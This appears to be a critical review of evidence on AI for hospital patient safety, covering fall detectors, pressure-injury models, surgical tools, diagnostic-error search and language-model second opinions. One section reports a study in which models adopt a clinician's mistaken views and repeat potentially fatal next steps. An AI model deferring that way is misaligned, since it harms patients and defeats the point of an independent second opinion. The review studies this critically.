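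More varied training data helped, and a model trained on all eight staged collections scored 0.61 for genuine falls and 0.39 for people on the floor. Schneider and colleagues also generated 12,000 artificial videos, many of which show people who stay down. Models trained on these videos recognized fallen people better than large general-purpose models, which kept confusing them with people lying down. This would be a serious problem on a ward, where patients lie down for much of the day.

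False alarms also matter more on a ward than in a laboratory because real falls are rare. If a ward has 1.3 falls per 1,000 patient-days and its detector raises one false alarm per patient every ten days, staff would get about 77 false alarms for every fall.

### Falls counted on real wards

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 counted falls among patients monitored by cameras or radar.

| Country and sensor | Comparison group | Falls with the new system | Falls in the comparison group |
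|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, cameras | Same ward before installation | 17 (1.0 per 1,000 patient-days) | 20 (1.3) |
| Switzerland, radar | Rooms with pressure mats | 12 (11.5) | 17 (22.6) |
| Italy, cameras | Beds without cameras | 5 (2.8) | 15 (6.7) |
| Malaysia, cameras | Whole ward a year earlier | 1 (among 30 patients) | 6 |

The Swiss counts are calculated from the published rates and include only falls linked to leaving the bed.

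All four studies found fewer falls with the new system, but none randomized patients, and the numbers are small. The Korean study shows that a good laboratory result guarantees little. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that had detected 99.7% of falls in a performance test, though its specificity was not reported. The study compared 3,002 admissions to a cancer ward after the cameras came into use with 3,002 matched admissions from before.

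The odds of a fall were 18% lower with the cameras before the team adjusted for patients' weight and fall risk, and 48% higher after the adjustment. Each result is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. The adjusted result is especially weak because 13 of the 37 patients who fell had no recorded risk score. Six patients were injured in falls with the cameras and four without them, too few to interpret.

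The design of the alerts may partly explain the result. The system warned nurses when a patient was lying or sitting on the floor, squatting or bending over, which was often too late to prevent the fall. Such alerts could still shorten the time a patient spends on the floor, but the researchers had no data on how quickly nurses responded.

The Swiss and Italian systems were designed to warn earlier, when a patient began to leave the bed. *Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System* traces this approach to a 1985 alarm that connected the patient to the bed with a cord, and finds that evidence of benefit is still limited 40 years later.

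The Swiss study, *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026), has the most reliable count of falls because it checked suspected falls against thermal video as well as staff records. Patients with delirium went to whichever room was free, and each room had either a ceiling radar or a bedside pressure mat. The radar rooms had about half the rate of falls linked to leaving the bed. They also had fewer warnings, and nurses spent a median of 16 minutes a day responding to them, compared with 23 minutes in the mat rooms.

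Every patient had some kind of alarm, so the study cannot show how radar compares with no alarm. Part of the difference may be harm from the mats, which are about a centimetre thick and, the researchers say, may make patients stumble. The small numbers also leave a lot of uncertainty. Neither system covered the bathrooms, corridors and other places where 20 of the 49 falls on the unit happened.

Gervasi, Perego and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients*, reported the largest adjusted effect, a 79% lower fall rate in the Italian hospital beds with cameras. The crude rate was 57% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 88% lower to 24% higher. The hospital had given these beds to higher-risk patients, which could explain why the benefit grew after adjustment.

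The published interval for the adjusted result is much narrower, from 62% to 88% lower, but 20 falls are too few to support such precision. The team rescaled the standard errors in its regression using a method that shrinks them when events are this rare. The same method makes the crude comparison look more certain than it is, giving an interval of 28% to 75% lower.

The five falls in the monitored beds are more informative than the percentages. The system detected the danger and alerted nurses before each one, but the nurses could not get there in time.

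The Malaysian study *AI-based patient monitoring for fall prevention in stroke patients* (Danial, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reported an 83% reduction in falls. That figure compares one fall among 30 monitored patients with six on the whole stroke ward the year before. The ward admitted 737 patients in the year of the study. If it had admitted even 200 the previous year, six falls would have been a lower rate than one in 30. Most of the monitored patients were at high risk, so a higher rate among them would not necessarily mean the system did harm, but the study provides no evidence that it reduced falls. One author worked for the manufacturer. After the alert, staff took 29 seconds to reach the patient who fell.

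A randomized trial of ordinary bed and chair alarms raises the question of whether better sensors would solve the main problem. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had 18 Australian wards either reduce their use of alarms or try to stop using them. Reducing alarm use narrowly met the preset limit of no more than two extra falls per 1,000 patient-days. The result for eliminating alarms was inconclusive. The limit was generous, since it was higher than the Korean ward's entire fall rate.

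Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive. AI may reduce false alarms, but nurses would still need time to reach the room.

One way around the delay is to have a person watch several patients by video and speak to them through a loudspeaker. Lee and colleagues cite a programme in which AI alerts supported these "virtual sitters" and falls dropped by 59%. *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals* sets out a study of ceiling sensors at several Swedish hospitals, which may provide a larger test of automatic alerts.

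### Pressure injuries

A pressure injury, or pressure ulcer, develops when a patient's weight cuts off the blood supply to the skin and the tissue beneath it. Nurses prevent these injuries by turning patients and using special mattresses and pads. A tool can help by identifying who is at risk or by showing where the pressure is.

The critical-care model that Bates and colleagues cite is an example of the first approach. It ranks patients by risk better than the Braden Scale does (AUC 0.79 versus 0.68), but that does not show that nurses who used it would prevent more ulcers.

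For the second approach, researchers have put sensors in beds and wheelchair cushions. Software uses the readings to detect when a patient has not moved and identify the skin at risk. Bates and colleagues report accuracies of up to 90% in experiments, but are uncertain whether the systems would lead staff to act earlier.

Pressure injuries are a particular problem in surgery because the patient may lie still for hours under sterile drapes that hide the skin. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in perioperative pressure injury management*, searched eight databases and found only six eligible studies, all from East Asia. They did not search Chinese-language databases, so they may have missed others. Five studies developed prediction models and one tested a pressure sensor. None of the models had external validation.

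The original papers presented the five models as tools for use before surgery, but the models relied on information that becomes available only during or after it. Their inputs included the length of the operation, time on a heart-lung machine, steroids given during surgery, and the patient's position on the table. For example, a nurse who has to choose the padding at 8 a.m. for an operation that will end at 1 p.m. cannot use a model that requires the operation's actual length, because that won't be known until 1 p.m.

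This flaw is easy to miss in a study of old records, where every value is already in the data set. It also makes the model look better than it could be at 8 a.m., because a long operation is one of the main causes of the injury. A hospital can check for the flaw by listing when each input enters the record. Developers could replace the actual length with the surgeon's estimate, but would then have to retest the model. Or staff could run the original model at the end of surgery to decide who needs extra skin checks on the ward. Zeng and colleagues found no study of AI warnings in that period.

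The published AUCs, from 0.81 to 0.84, also don't show how much the models differ in usefulness. One model had an AUC of 0.81 but flagged only three of the 37 patients who developed an injury. It raised no false alarms among the other 112, so its accuracy was 77%, barely above the 75% it would have had if it had flagged no one.

The sensor study measured pressure beneath 47 heart-surgery patients. Among those who later developed a pressure injury, pressure at the base of the spine rose markedly after two hours. That suggests when staff might move a patient, if the surgeon can safely allow it, but nobody has yet tested whether moving patients then prevents injuries.

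### Judging risk before an operation

Surgical risk models estimate a patient's chance of dying or having a complication. A surgical team could use this estimate to discuss alternatives with the patient, prepare an intensive-care bed or call in a more experienced surgeon.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* (Ahmed, Othman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 publications on AI used before, during and after surgery. One of the better-tested tools is POTTER, a risk calculator for emergency surgery. It predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.92 in the 51,457 operations used to develop it, and 0.93 in a later validation on 4,171 patients.

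Another model flagged 13% of 1.25 million surgical patients at 20 US hospitals, and 52% of the deaths occurred in that group. Flagged patients were about seven times as likely to die as the others. But nearly half of the deaths were among unflagged patients, so a hospital could not safely relax its care for them. Many deaths among surgical patients result from the patient's illness rather than surgical harm, so predicting deaths well does not identify which ones better care could prevent.

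Predictions of surgical complications can also come too late for some decisions. One group combined 87 measurements from before surgery with 94 from during it and predicted major complications with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90, which were 0.04 to 0.07 higher than with the preoperative measurements alone. The combined model could help staff decide where a patient should recover, but a patient deciding whether to have the operation can use only the less accurate preoperative model.

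Ahmed and colleagues' review needs checking against its sources. They cite Choudhury and Asan for a review of 43 tools for decisions before surgery, but Choudhury and Asan's paper covers 53 studies of drug safety, clinical reports and alarms. The review's general conclusion that most of the evidence is retrospective, from one hospital or from prototypes is more reliable.

### Checking an operation on video

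Keyhole surgery already produces video, because the surgeon works from a camera inside the body. Much of the safety research concerns gallbladder removal, in which a surgeon can mistake the main bile duct for the small duct that needs cutting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2022) links bile-duct injury to a threefold increase in deaths within a year.

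To avoid injuring the bile duct when removing a gallbladder, surgeons clear away tissue until they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. They call this the critical view of safety. A program called DeepCVS assesses this view by outlining the anatomy in the image and then determining whether it meets the criteria. Another program, GoNoGoNet, marks where it is safe or unsafe to cut.

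Published results for recognizing the critical view vary widely. Bates and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95% for one system, while Ahmed and colleagues cite a balanced accuracy of 72% for another. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a program that always gave the same answer would score 50%. A system that scored 72% would often give wrong prompts, and a false "safe" could be worse than no prompt if it reassured a surgeon who had doubts.

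Counting instruments seems easier, and could stop a surgical team from leaving one inside a patient. Ahmed and colleagues describe a program that identified 11 types of keyhole instrument with 99.4% precision, but its developers had not tested it in human surgery. Precision also doesn't account for instruments the program missed, which matter most for this purpose. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* reports that even non-experts identify surgical tools almost perfectly and far outperform AI.

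Hospitals have begun testing such systems during surgery. Researchers in Strasbourg ran several programs at once during gallbladder operations in experimental operating rooms, according to BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room a step closer to reality*. TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) describes a May 2026 operation at a London hospital as the first of its kind. Stockport's NHS trust is piloting voice recognition to reduce surgical errors, according to National Health Executive's *Trust pioneers voice recognition technology to enhance surgical patient safety* (2026). These trials can show that the technology runs fast enough and that staff will use it, but a single operation or small pilot cannot establish whether it reduces complications.

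Hospitals can also analyse recordings afterwards. *What Really Makes Surgery Safer* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes Patricia Trbovich's research with operating-room "black boxes", which record the team and its equipment as well as the operation. Trbovich uses the recordings to look for faults in the system around the surgeon. The results aren't needed immediately, so people can check the software's output before anyone acts on it.

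Randomized trials provide little evidence on whether AI makes operations safer, apart from trials of software that predicts low blood pressure. If three in every 1,000 gallbladder operations injured the bile duct and an AI tool halved that rate, a trial would need about 31,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could test whether surgeons achieve the critical view of safety more often, but it would not show how many injuries that prevents.

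## Finding and preventing diagnostic errors

A wrong diagnosis may take months to discover, and sometimes nobody ever notices it, whereas a fall is obvious at once and surgical injuries usually show within days or weeks. AI can help a doctor make the right diagnosis, or it can search records for diagnoses that doctors have already missed or delayed. Reviews often group these two very different tasks under "diagnostic error".

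Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden dizziness and vomiting. The doctor diagnoses an inner-ear infection and sends him home. Two days later he comes back unable to walk straight, and a scan shows a stroke in the part of the brain that controls balance.

A doctor using a diagnostic aid would enter the man's symptoms and examination findings during the first visit. The software would list possible causes, including a stroke, and suggest ways to tell them apart. If the doctor acted on the list, treatment could start two days earlier.

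A search tool would use a simple rule to select the patient's record, but only after he had returned and needed admission within 72 hours. A language model would then read the notes from both visits, and a doctor would decide whether the first visit was a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis. This review would come too late to help him, but the department might learn that it often sends similar patients home.

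Bates and colleagues assigned 73 papers to diagnostic errors, but they excluded studies that only measure harm, which leaves out at least some search tools. They give figures for two examples. An electronic "nose" that analyses breath distinguished lung cancer patients from people without cancer with 87% sensitivity and 71% specificity. A program for deciding how urgently emergency patients need care was right more than 99% of the time, 13% better than traditional methods. These figures measure accuracy and don't show that fewer patients got a wrong or late diagnosis. The reviewers also write that machine learning has widely reduced errors in reading medical images, but they cite another review for this.

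### Why a missed diagnosis is hard to label

Bates and colleagues consider large databases of accurately recorded errors the most important requirement for building tools to reduce diagnostic errors. Such databases are hard to create, partly because a patient's notes may not show whether the doctor made an error. In the invented case, the stroke may have caused no distinctive signs on the first day, so most doctors would have sent the man home, or the doctor may have skipped a balance test that would have revealed it.

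In *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, Tabaie, Tran and colleagues (2024) explain that a diagnosis develops over time, so it is often unclear when, if ever, doctors could have reached the right one. Many hospitals do not track diagnostic errors, even if they track other kinds of harm. Staff do not label them in the notes either. In 20,848 notes, the team found no mention of "misdiagnosis", "missed diagnosis" or "diagnostic error", only hints such as "insufficient data to make a diagnosis".

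Reviewers need to know what happened later to identify diagnostic errors, but that knowledge can make the early signs look clearer than they were. In *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, which tested a standard questionnaire for judging possible errors, the reviewer could consult records from up to a year after the visit.

A revised version of the questionnaire has 13 items, each rated from 1 to 7. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two doctors used it. On the item that decides whether there was a missed opportunity, a rating of 5 or more meant an error, 2 or less meant no error, and 3 or 4 meant "unsure". Senior colleagues helped settle the unsure cases and the disagreements. The final labels record only "error" or "no error", so a program trained on them would have no information about which cases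 had been close.

Reviewers disagree about missed diagnoses, as they do about other harm. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026), two emergency doctors judged each of 288 records. They agreed on 81.9% and disagreed on 52 records, more than the 39 that the team finally classed as missed diagnoses. Two people who each picked 13% of the records at random would agree on about 77% of them, mostly because both would leave the same records unmarked. The team reported chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 out of 1, a more favorable result than this comparison suggests, because its measure assumes that much less agreement arises by chance.

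Researchers can avoid disputed labels by inserting the errors themselves. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) uses pairs of notes that differ in one sentence, which is correct in one note and wrong in the other. A model that called every note wrong would catch every inserted error, so the study tests whether a model flags the note with the error and accepts the correct one. It finds that models can locate the relevant evidence but cannot judge it, and that standard measures hide this weakness.

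Planted errors are also simpler than many real ones. The diagnosis might be the only false statement in the first note about the dizzy man, and the mistake could be that the doctor never did a particular test.

### Searching records for missed diagnoses

Tabaie and colleagues trained a model to identify patients with diagnostic errors, using weighted word counts from the patients' clinical notes. The labels came from an existing programme in which a doctor and a nurse review selected hospital stays at ten US hospitals. The reviewers had found a diagnostic error in 126 of 1,704 patients (7.4%).

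The best model had an AUC of 0.885, a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 24%. At those rates, reviewers could read about 420 patients' records instead of 1,704 and still find 101 of the 126 errors.

These results probably overstate how well the model works. The team kept the 250 of 2,227 words that were statistically associated with error, but about 111 words would pass the threshold by chance. The description of the methods suggests that the team used all the patients to choose the words before setting some aside for testing. If so, the test patients had already influenced the model. Two of the six words most strongly linked to errors were "pair" and "prefer", which have no obvious connection with misdiagnosis. More than half of the patients had died, so the model may work differently on ordinary admissions. The team has not tested it at another health system or on new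 patients.

In *Applying machine learning and natural language processing to patient safety event reports*, Tabaie, Tran and colleagues (2026) searched staff reports for patterns in cardiovascular diagnostic errors.

A search for diagnostic errors can start with simple rules instead of AI. HealthDay's *Rules-Based Electronic Triggers Effectively ID Missed Opportunities in Diagnosis* (2024) describes a study at US Veterans Affairs hospitals and clinics that found such rules useful for detecting missed diagnoses after emergency visits. However, most records these rules select contain no error, and language models could reduce how much reviewers have to read.

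Marks and colleagues tested six models on records selected by two rules. One rule selected patients who went home from the emergency department and needed admission within 72 hours. The other selected patients who moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours.

| Model | Missed diagnoses found, 72-hour returns | Flags that were correct | Missed diagnoses found, moves to intensive care | Flags that were correct |
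|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 19% | 10 of 18 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 of 21 | 17% | 4 of 18 | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 of 21 | 20% | 4 of 18 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 12 of 21 | 17% | 6 of 18 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 21 | 22% | 4 of 18 | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 of 21 | 24% | 1 of 18 | 33% |

The oldest Claude model found the most missed diagnoses, but the team had developed the prompt with that model and used the same prompt for the others. The study's results for the 72-hour returns match those of the earlier study of ten emergency departments, so the two studies probably share cases and should not count as separate evidence.

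All six models found a smaller share of the errors among transfers to intensive care than among 72-hour returns, but a larger share of their flags were correct. Even the most sensitive model missed nearly half of the errors among the transfers. GPT-5 distinguished errors from other records better among the transfers than among the returns (AUC 0.82 versus 0.66), while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse (0.61 versus 0.73). A model that performs well on records selected by one rule therefore may not perform well on records selected by another.

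GPT-5 mini agreed with individual doctors more than any other model, although it found the fewest missed diagnoses. Most records contained no error, so a model that rarely flagged anything would usually agree with the doctors. A hospital that chose a model by its overall agreement with doctors could therefore choose one that finds very few errors.

The models also gave each record a probability, which let the team set its own cut-offs. Using the best model for each rule and a cut-off that still caught at least 80% of the errors would have reduced one doctor's reading time from 24 hours to 12.2. The team chose the models and cut-offs using the same records it used to calculate the savings, so a hospital would probably save less time on new cases.

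A similar tool can flag patients who need follow-up before a delay harms them. Radiologists often recommend another scan in a few months, for instance to check whether a spot on the lung has grown, but the patient may never get it. Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* reports that a model substantially improved one health system's process for flagging such patients. This task avoids much of the labelling problem because the radiologist has already written down what should happen next.

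### Second opinions from language models

The largest reported gains come from comparisons between doctors and a model working alone. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system simulates a panel of medical experts that works through a case step by step. According to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It also chose tests with lower estimated costs, but the comparison took place in a controlled simulation, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes. Better accuracy on complex cases is also weak evidence of better accuracy on the routine complaints, such as sore throats and back pain, that general doctors mostly see.

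A study at a Boston hospital came closer to practice by using real emergency records. An OpenAI model from 2024 made better diagnoses than two experienced doctors, using only the information available to the treating doctors at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). But staff had already decided which findings were worth collecting, so the model would have no information about how a dizzy patient walked if nobody had checked.

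Hospitals would normally give such a model to doctors rather than use it alone, but access to a good model does not always improve doctors' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently failed to use much of what it could offer.

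In a 2026 rheumatology trial, a language model made doctors faster but not more accurate. Doctors named the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed, which European regulators have cleared for diagnosis, and in 35.0% without it, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*. The model alone also scored 33.3%, so copying its first choice could not have helped much. Doctors took an average of 94 seconds a case with the model and 206 without it, RheumNow reports.

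*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of a model's advice also had a large effect on doctors' accuracy in reading radiology cases. Accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with a model's standard output and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The dizzy man's doctor needed a list of alternative diagnoses. Large language models are worse at producing such lists than at naming the final diagnosis, according to a study described in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

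### How a doctor's opinion changes the model's

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models stay independent after a doctor shares an opinion, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first assessed the case without clinician input, then reassessed it with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, along with instructions to do its own analysis.

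When the list came from an expert and contained the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis and proposed poor next steps, the models included the diagnosis an average of 5.4 points less often. The rate for GPT-4o, from 2024, fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for one version of Gemini 3 Pro did not fall.

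Sharing an opinion with the model is still risky, even though the average gain was larger than the average loss. The loss occurred when the clinician had missed the diagnosis and most needed help, whereas the clinician already had the correct diagnosis on the list in the cases that showed a gain, and some of that gain was copying. If the dizzy man's doctor asked the model to comment on an inner-ear infection, the model might become less likely to mention a stroke. Asking for the model's opinion before sharing their own would avoid this.

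The models also repeated poor next steps that expert raters had judged capable of causing death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting 11.1%.

Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. One was to run a model 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this method, the average share of potentially fatal steps that the model repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The other was to tell the model that the clinician was uncertain. In the three models tested, this restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. The study used simulations, so it does not show how often doctors would follow the bad advice.

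### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

The strongest real-world test took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years' training and often no senior colleague to ask. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit and warn them of possible mistakes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an early study, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It estimated that the tool could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone.

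*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were more likely to consider the recorded diagnosis appropriate when the officer had the AI tool (odds ratio 1.74). But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

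One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the team estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. This result is compatible with a modest benefit but does not establish one.

Better notes may explain part of the improvement in diagnoses, because the experts judged the diagnoses from the officers' notes, and officers with the tool wrote fuller ones. The trial found no such improvement for particular conditions. New diagnoses of high blood pressure and diagnoses of malnutrition in young children were about as common in both groups.

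Officers often did not take the tool's advice, which may also have limited its effect. The experts examined 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated about 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%.

A 14-day measure can also miss some of the benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and credits the tool with stopping her from sending the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such a child might seem well for the next two weeks even if the defect were missed, so the trial could record the same outcome either way.

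### ECRI's top concern for 2026

Bates and colleagues listed diagnostic errors among the harms that AI could do most to reduce. The US non-profit ECRI ranked "navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma" first among its ten patient-safety concerns for 2026. In *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma*, ECRI warns that clinicians may rely too heavily on AI and lose the habit of thinking critically. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List* (2026) lists other risks, including biased training data and invented answers that users may not recognize as wrong.

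The ranking is based on expert judgement rather than a count of injured patients. ECRI and a partner organization gathered proposals from research, event reports and public nominations for a panel of their experts to assess, according to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026). ECRI's summary gives no figure for misdiagnoses caused by AI. The misuse of AI chatbots tops ECRI's separate list of technology hazards for 2026. Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI chooses those hazards for urgency, not necessarily because they cause the most frequent or severe incidents.

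More measurements support the case for large gains, but most are of a model's accuracy on cases or records. Lopez and colleagues support ECRI's concern by showing how a mistaken doctor and a model that agrees too readily can reinforce each other, but they don't show how often this happens. The Kenyan trial measured what happened to patients, and its results give little support to either extreme. It found no clear reduction in treatment failures, and an independent review attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospitalizations to the tool.

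Nobody can yet say how many misdiagnoses AI causes or prevents in ordinary care, partly because hospitals record so few diagnostic errors. ECRI's fifth concern for 2026 is the failure to recognize and report harm. ECRI recommends that staff document each use of AI in a diagnosis and how it affected the decision. A reviewer of the dizzy man's case could then tell whether the software had suggested a stroke and the doctor had dismissed it, or whether both had diagnosed an ear infection.

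## Why accuracy in one hospital may not carry over to another

Developers usually test a model on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data, but a hospital that buys the model needs to know how well it will work on its own patients. Accuracy often drops at the new hospital, sometimes enough to make a useful model unsafe, although sometimes much of the drop comes from measuring accuracy differently in the two places. A hospital with enough records of its own may be able to recover part of the loss by retraining the model on them.

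### From held-out data to a randomized trial

In the simplest test, the developer holds out some patients at random, perhaps a fifth, trains the model on the rest and scores it on the held-out patients. This guards against overfitting, in which a model picks up coincidences in its training data, such as a rare drug that happened to be on the charts of several patients who fell. But the held-out patients had the same doctors, laboratory and record system as the training patients, so a model that depends on local habits can still pass.

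| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the same hospital | The model only memorized its training cases | It may depend on how that hospital worked in those years |
| Later patients at the same hospital | The accuracy came from conditions that have since changed | It may depend on local patients or habits |
| Patients at another hospital | The accuracy came from the habits of one hospital | A third hospital may differ, and old records may include data that arrive too late in practice |
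| Silent running on current patients | The model fails on live data | Staff may ignore the alerts, or act on them without helping the patient |
| Randomized trial | Chance or a difference between the groups explains the result | Hospitals unlike those in the trial may get a different result |

In silent running, the model scores current patients but staff do not see the results. This reveals which inputs are complete in old records but arrive late on a ward. The pressure-injury models that needed the length of an operation before it began would have failed immediately. Silent running also prevents alerts from affecting the measurements, because staff cannot change a patient's treatment in response to alerts they do not see.

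The tests are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger test does not always make a weaker one unnecessary. A silent run at the developer's own hospital provides no evidence about other hospitals, and a randomized trial in Nairobi clinics cannot show how the same tool would perform in a Boston emergency department. Xu and colleagues found external validation in only a small share of the records they reviewed, but because of how they selected studies, that share is not a reliable estimate for the field.

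### Why accuracy falls

Hospitals treat different patients, which can change how often a tool's flags are correct. The invented tool from earlier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 14% of its flags are correct at a hospital where 2% of admissions involve the event. At a hospital where only 50 of 10,000 admissions (0.5%) do, it flags 40 of the 50 events and 995 of the 9,950 other admissions, so about 4% of its flags are correct. Staff there would have to check 26 patients instead of seven to find one event, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same. In practice, these usually change too, because the patients also differ in how ill they are and what other conditions they have.

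Hospitals also collect data differently. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model needs an early blood count. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 10% to 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without one. The researchers point to differences in staff routines, patient numbers and laboratory access.

A third cause is the definition of the outcome. One sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 on the same visits, depending on the definition of sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management* lists case definitions and how common sepsis is in the data among the influences on published scores.

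Finally, conditions change over time, for example when a hospital replaces its laboratory equipment or a new disease arrives, and the effect on accuracy is hard to predict. The Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk of death or an unplanned move to intensive care, was developed before COVID-19. At the University of Michigan, its AUC was 0.80 for patients with and without COVID-19, but in a different group of 500 COVID-19 patients it was 0.63. Dutta and colleagues checked their sepsis model weekly for five and a half months and found no decline, but that may be too short a period to reveal a slow one.

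### A lung-clot model at two hospitals

Doctors diagnose a clot in the lung with a CT scan, which exposes the patient to radiation and an injected dye. At most about one scan in ten finds a clot. In *Development and Performance of the Pulmonary Embolism Result Forecast Model (PERFORM)*, Banerjee, Sofela and colleagues (2019) tried to identify patients who could safely skip the scan. Their models used coded records from the year ending the day before the scan, including diagnoses, drugs, blood tests and vital signs.

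The team trained a neural network and a regression model on scans from Stanford, then tested both on 340 other Stanford scans and 244 scans from Duke University. Radiologists labelled the scans from both hospitals, so the definition of a clot was the same.

| | Stanford, held-out scans | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, regression model | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| AUC, neural network | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Clots missed by skipping scans below 20% risk, regression model | 2 of 200 | 15 of 39 |
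| Clots missed by skipping scans below 20% risk, neural network | 4 of 200 | 14 of 39 |

Bates and colleagues cite this work as a reason to validate every model externally, and give AUCs of 0.90 and 0.71. Those figures come from the paper's text, but its table doesn't show that pair of results for either model.

The share of clots missed shows the danger better than the AUCs do. If doctors had cancelled scans on the neural network's advice, they would have missed 2% of the clots at Stanford and 36% at Duke. Banerjee and colleagues emphasize that this would have avoided 147 scans at Duke, but few doctors would accept missing 36% of the clots in return.

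Patients at Duke were older than those at Stanford, with an average age of 70 compared with 61, and fewer had cancer (25% compared with 43%). The hospitals also differed in their results for D-dimer, a blood test that makes a clot unlikely if the result is negative. At Stanford, 7% of the recorded tests were negative, compared with 97% at Duke. Part of this gap arose because the team deliberately chose many Stanford patients with clots, so 61% had one, compared with 16% at Duke. The two hospitals may also have used the test for different kinds of patient, in which case a model trained at Stanford could give the wrong weight to the mere fact that a Duke doctor had ordered it. The study did not test which differences caused the drop.

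Of the two models, the regression model had the better AUC at Stanford but the worse at Duke. A hospital choosing between them on Stanford's results would have picked the wrong one. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the regression model had overfitted to Stanford's data.

The drop did not occur among outpatients, for whom the neural network's AUC was 0.81 at both hospitals. Three established points-based scores did little better than chance in these patients. Although the outpatient groups were small, with 100 patients at Stanford and 101 at Duke, the result suggests that a model's accuracy can carry over to another hospital for some kinds of patients but not others.

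### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, a University of Michigan team, also led by Andrew Wong, published an external test of Epic's sepsis model covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The team used a definition of sepsis close to the ones US health agencies use, and discarded scores the model produced after a doctor had begun to act. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its flags were correct.

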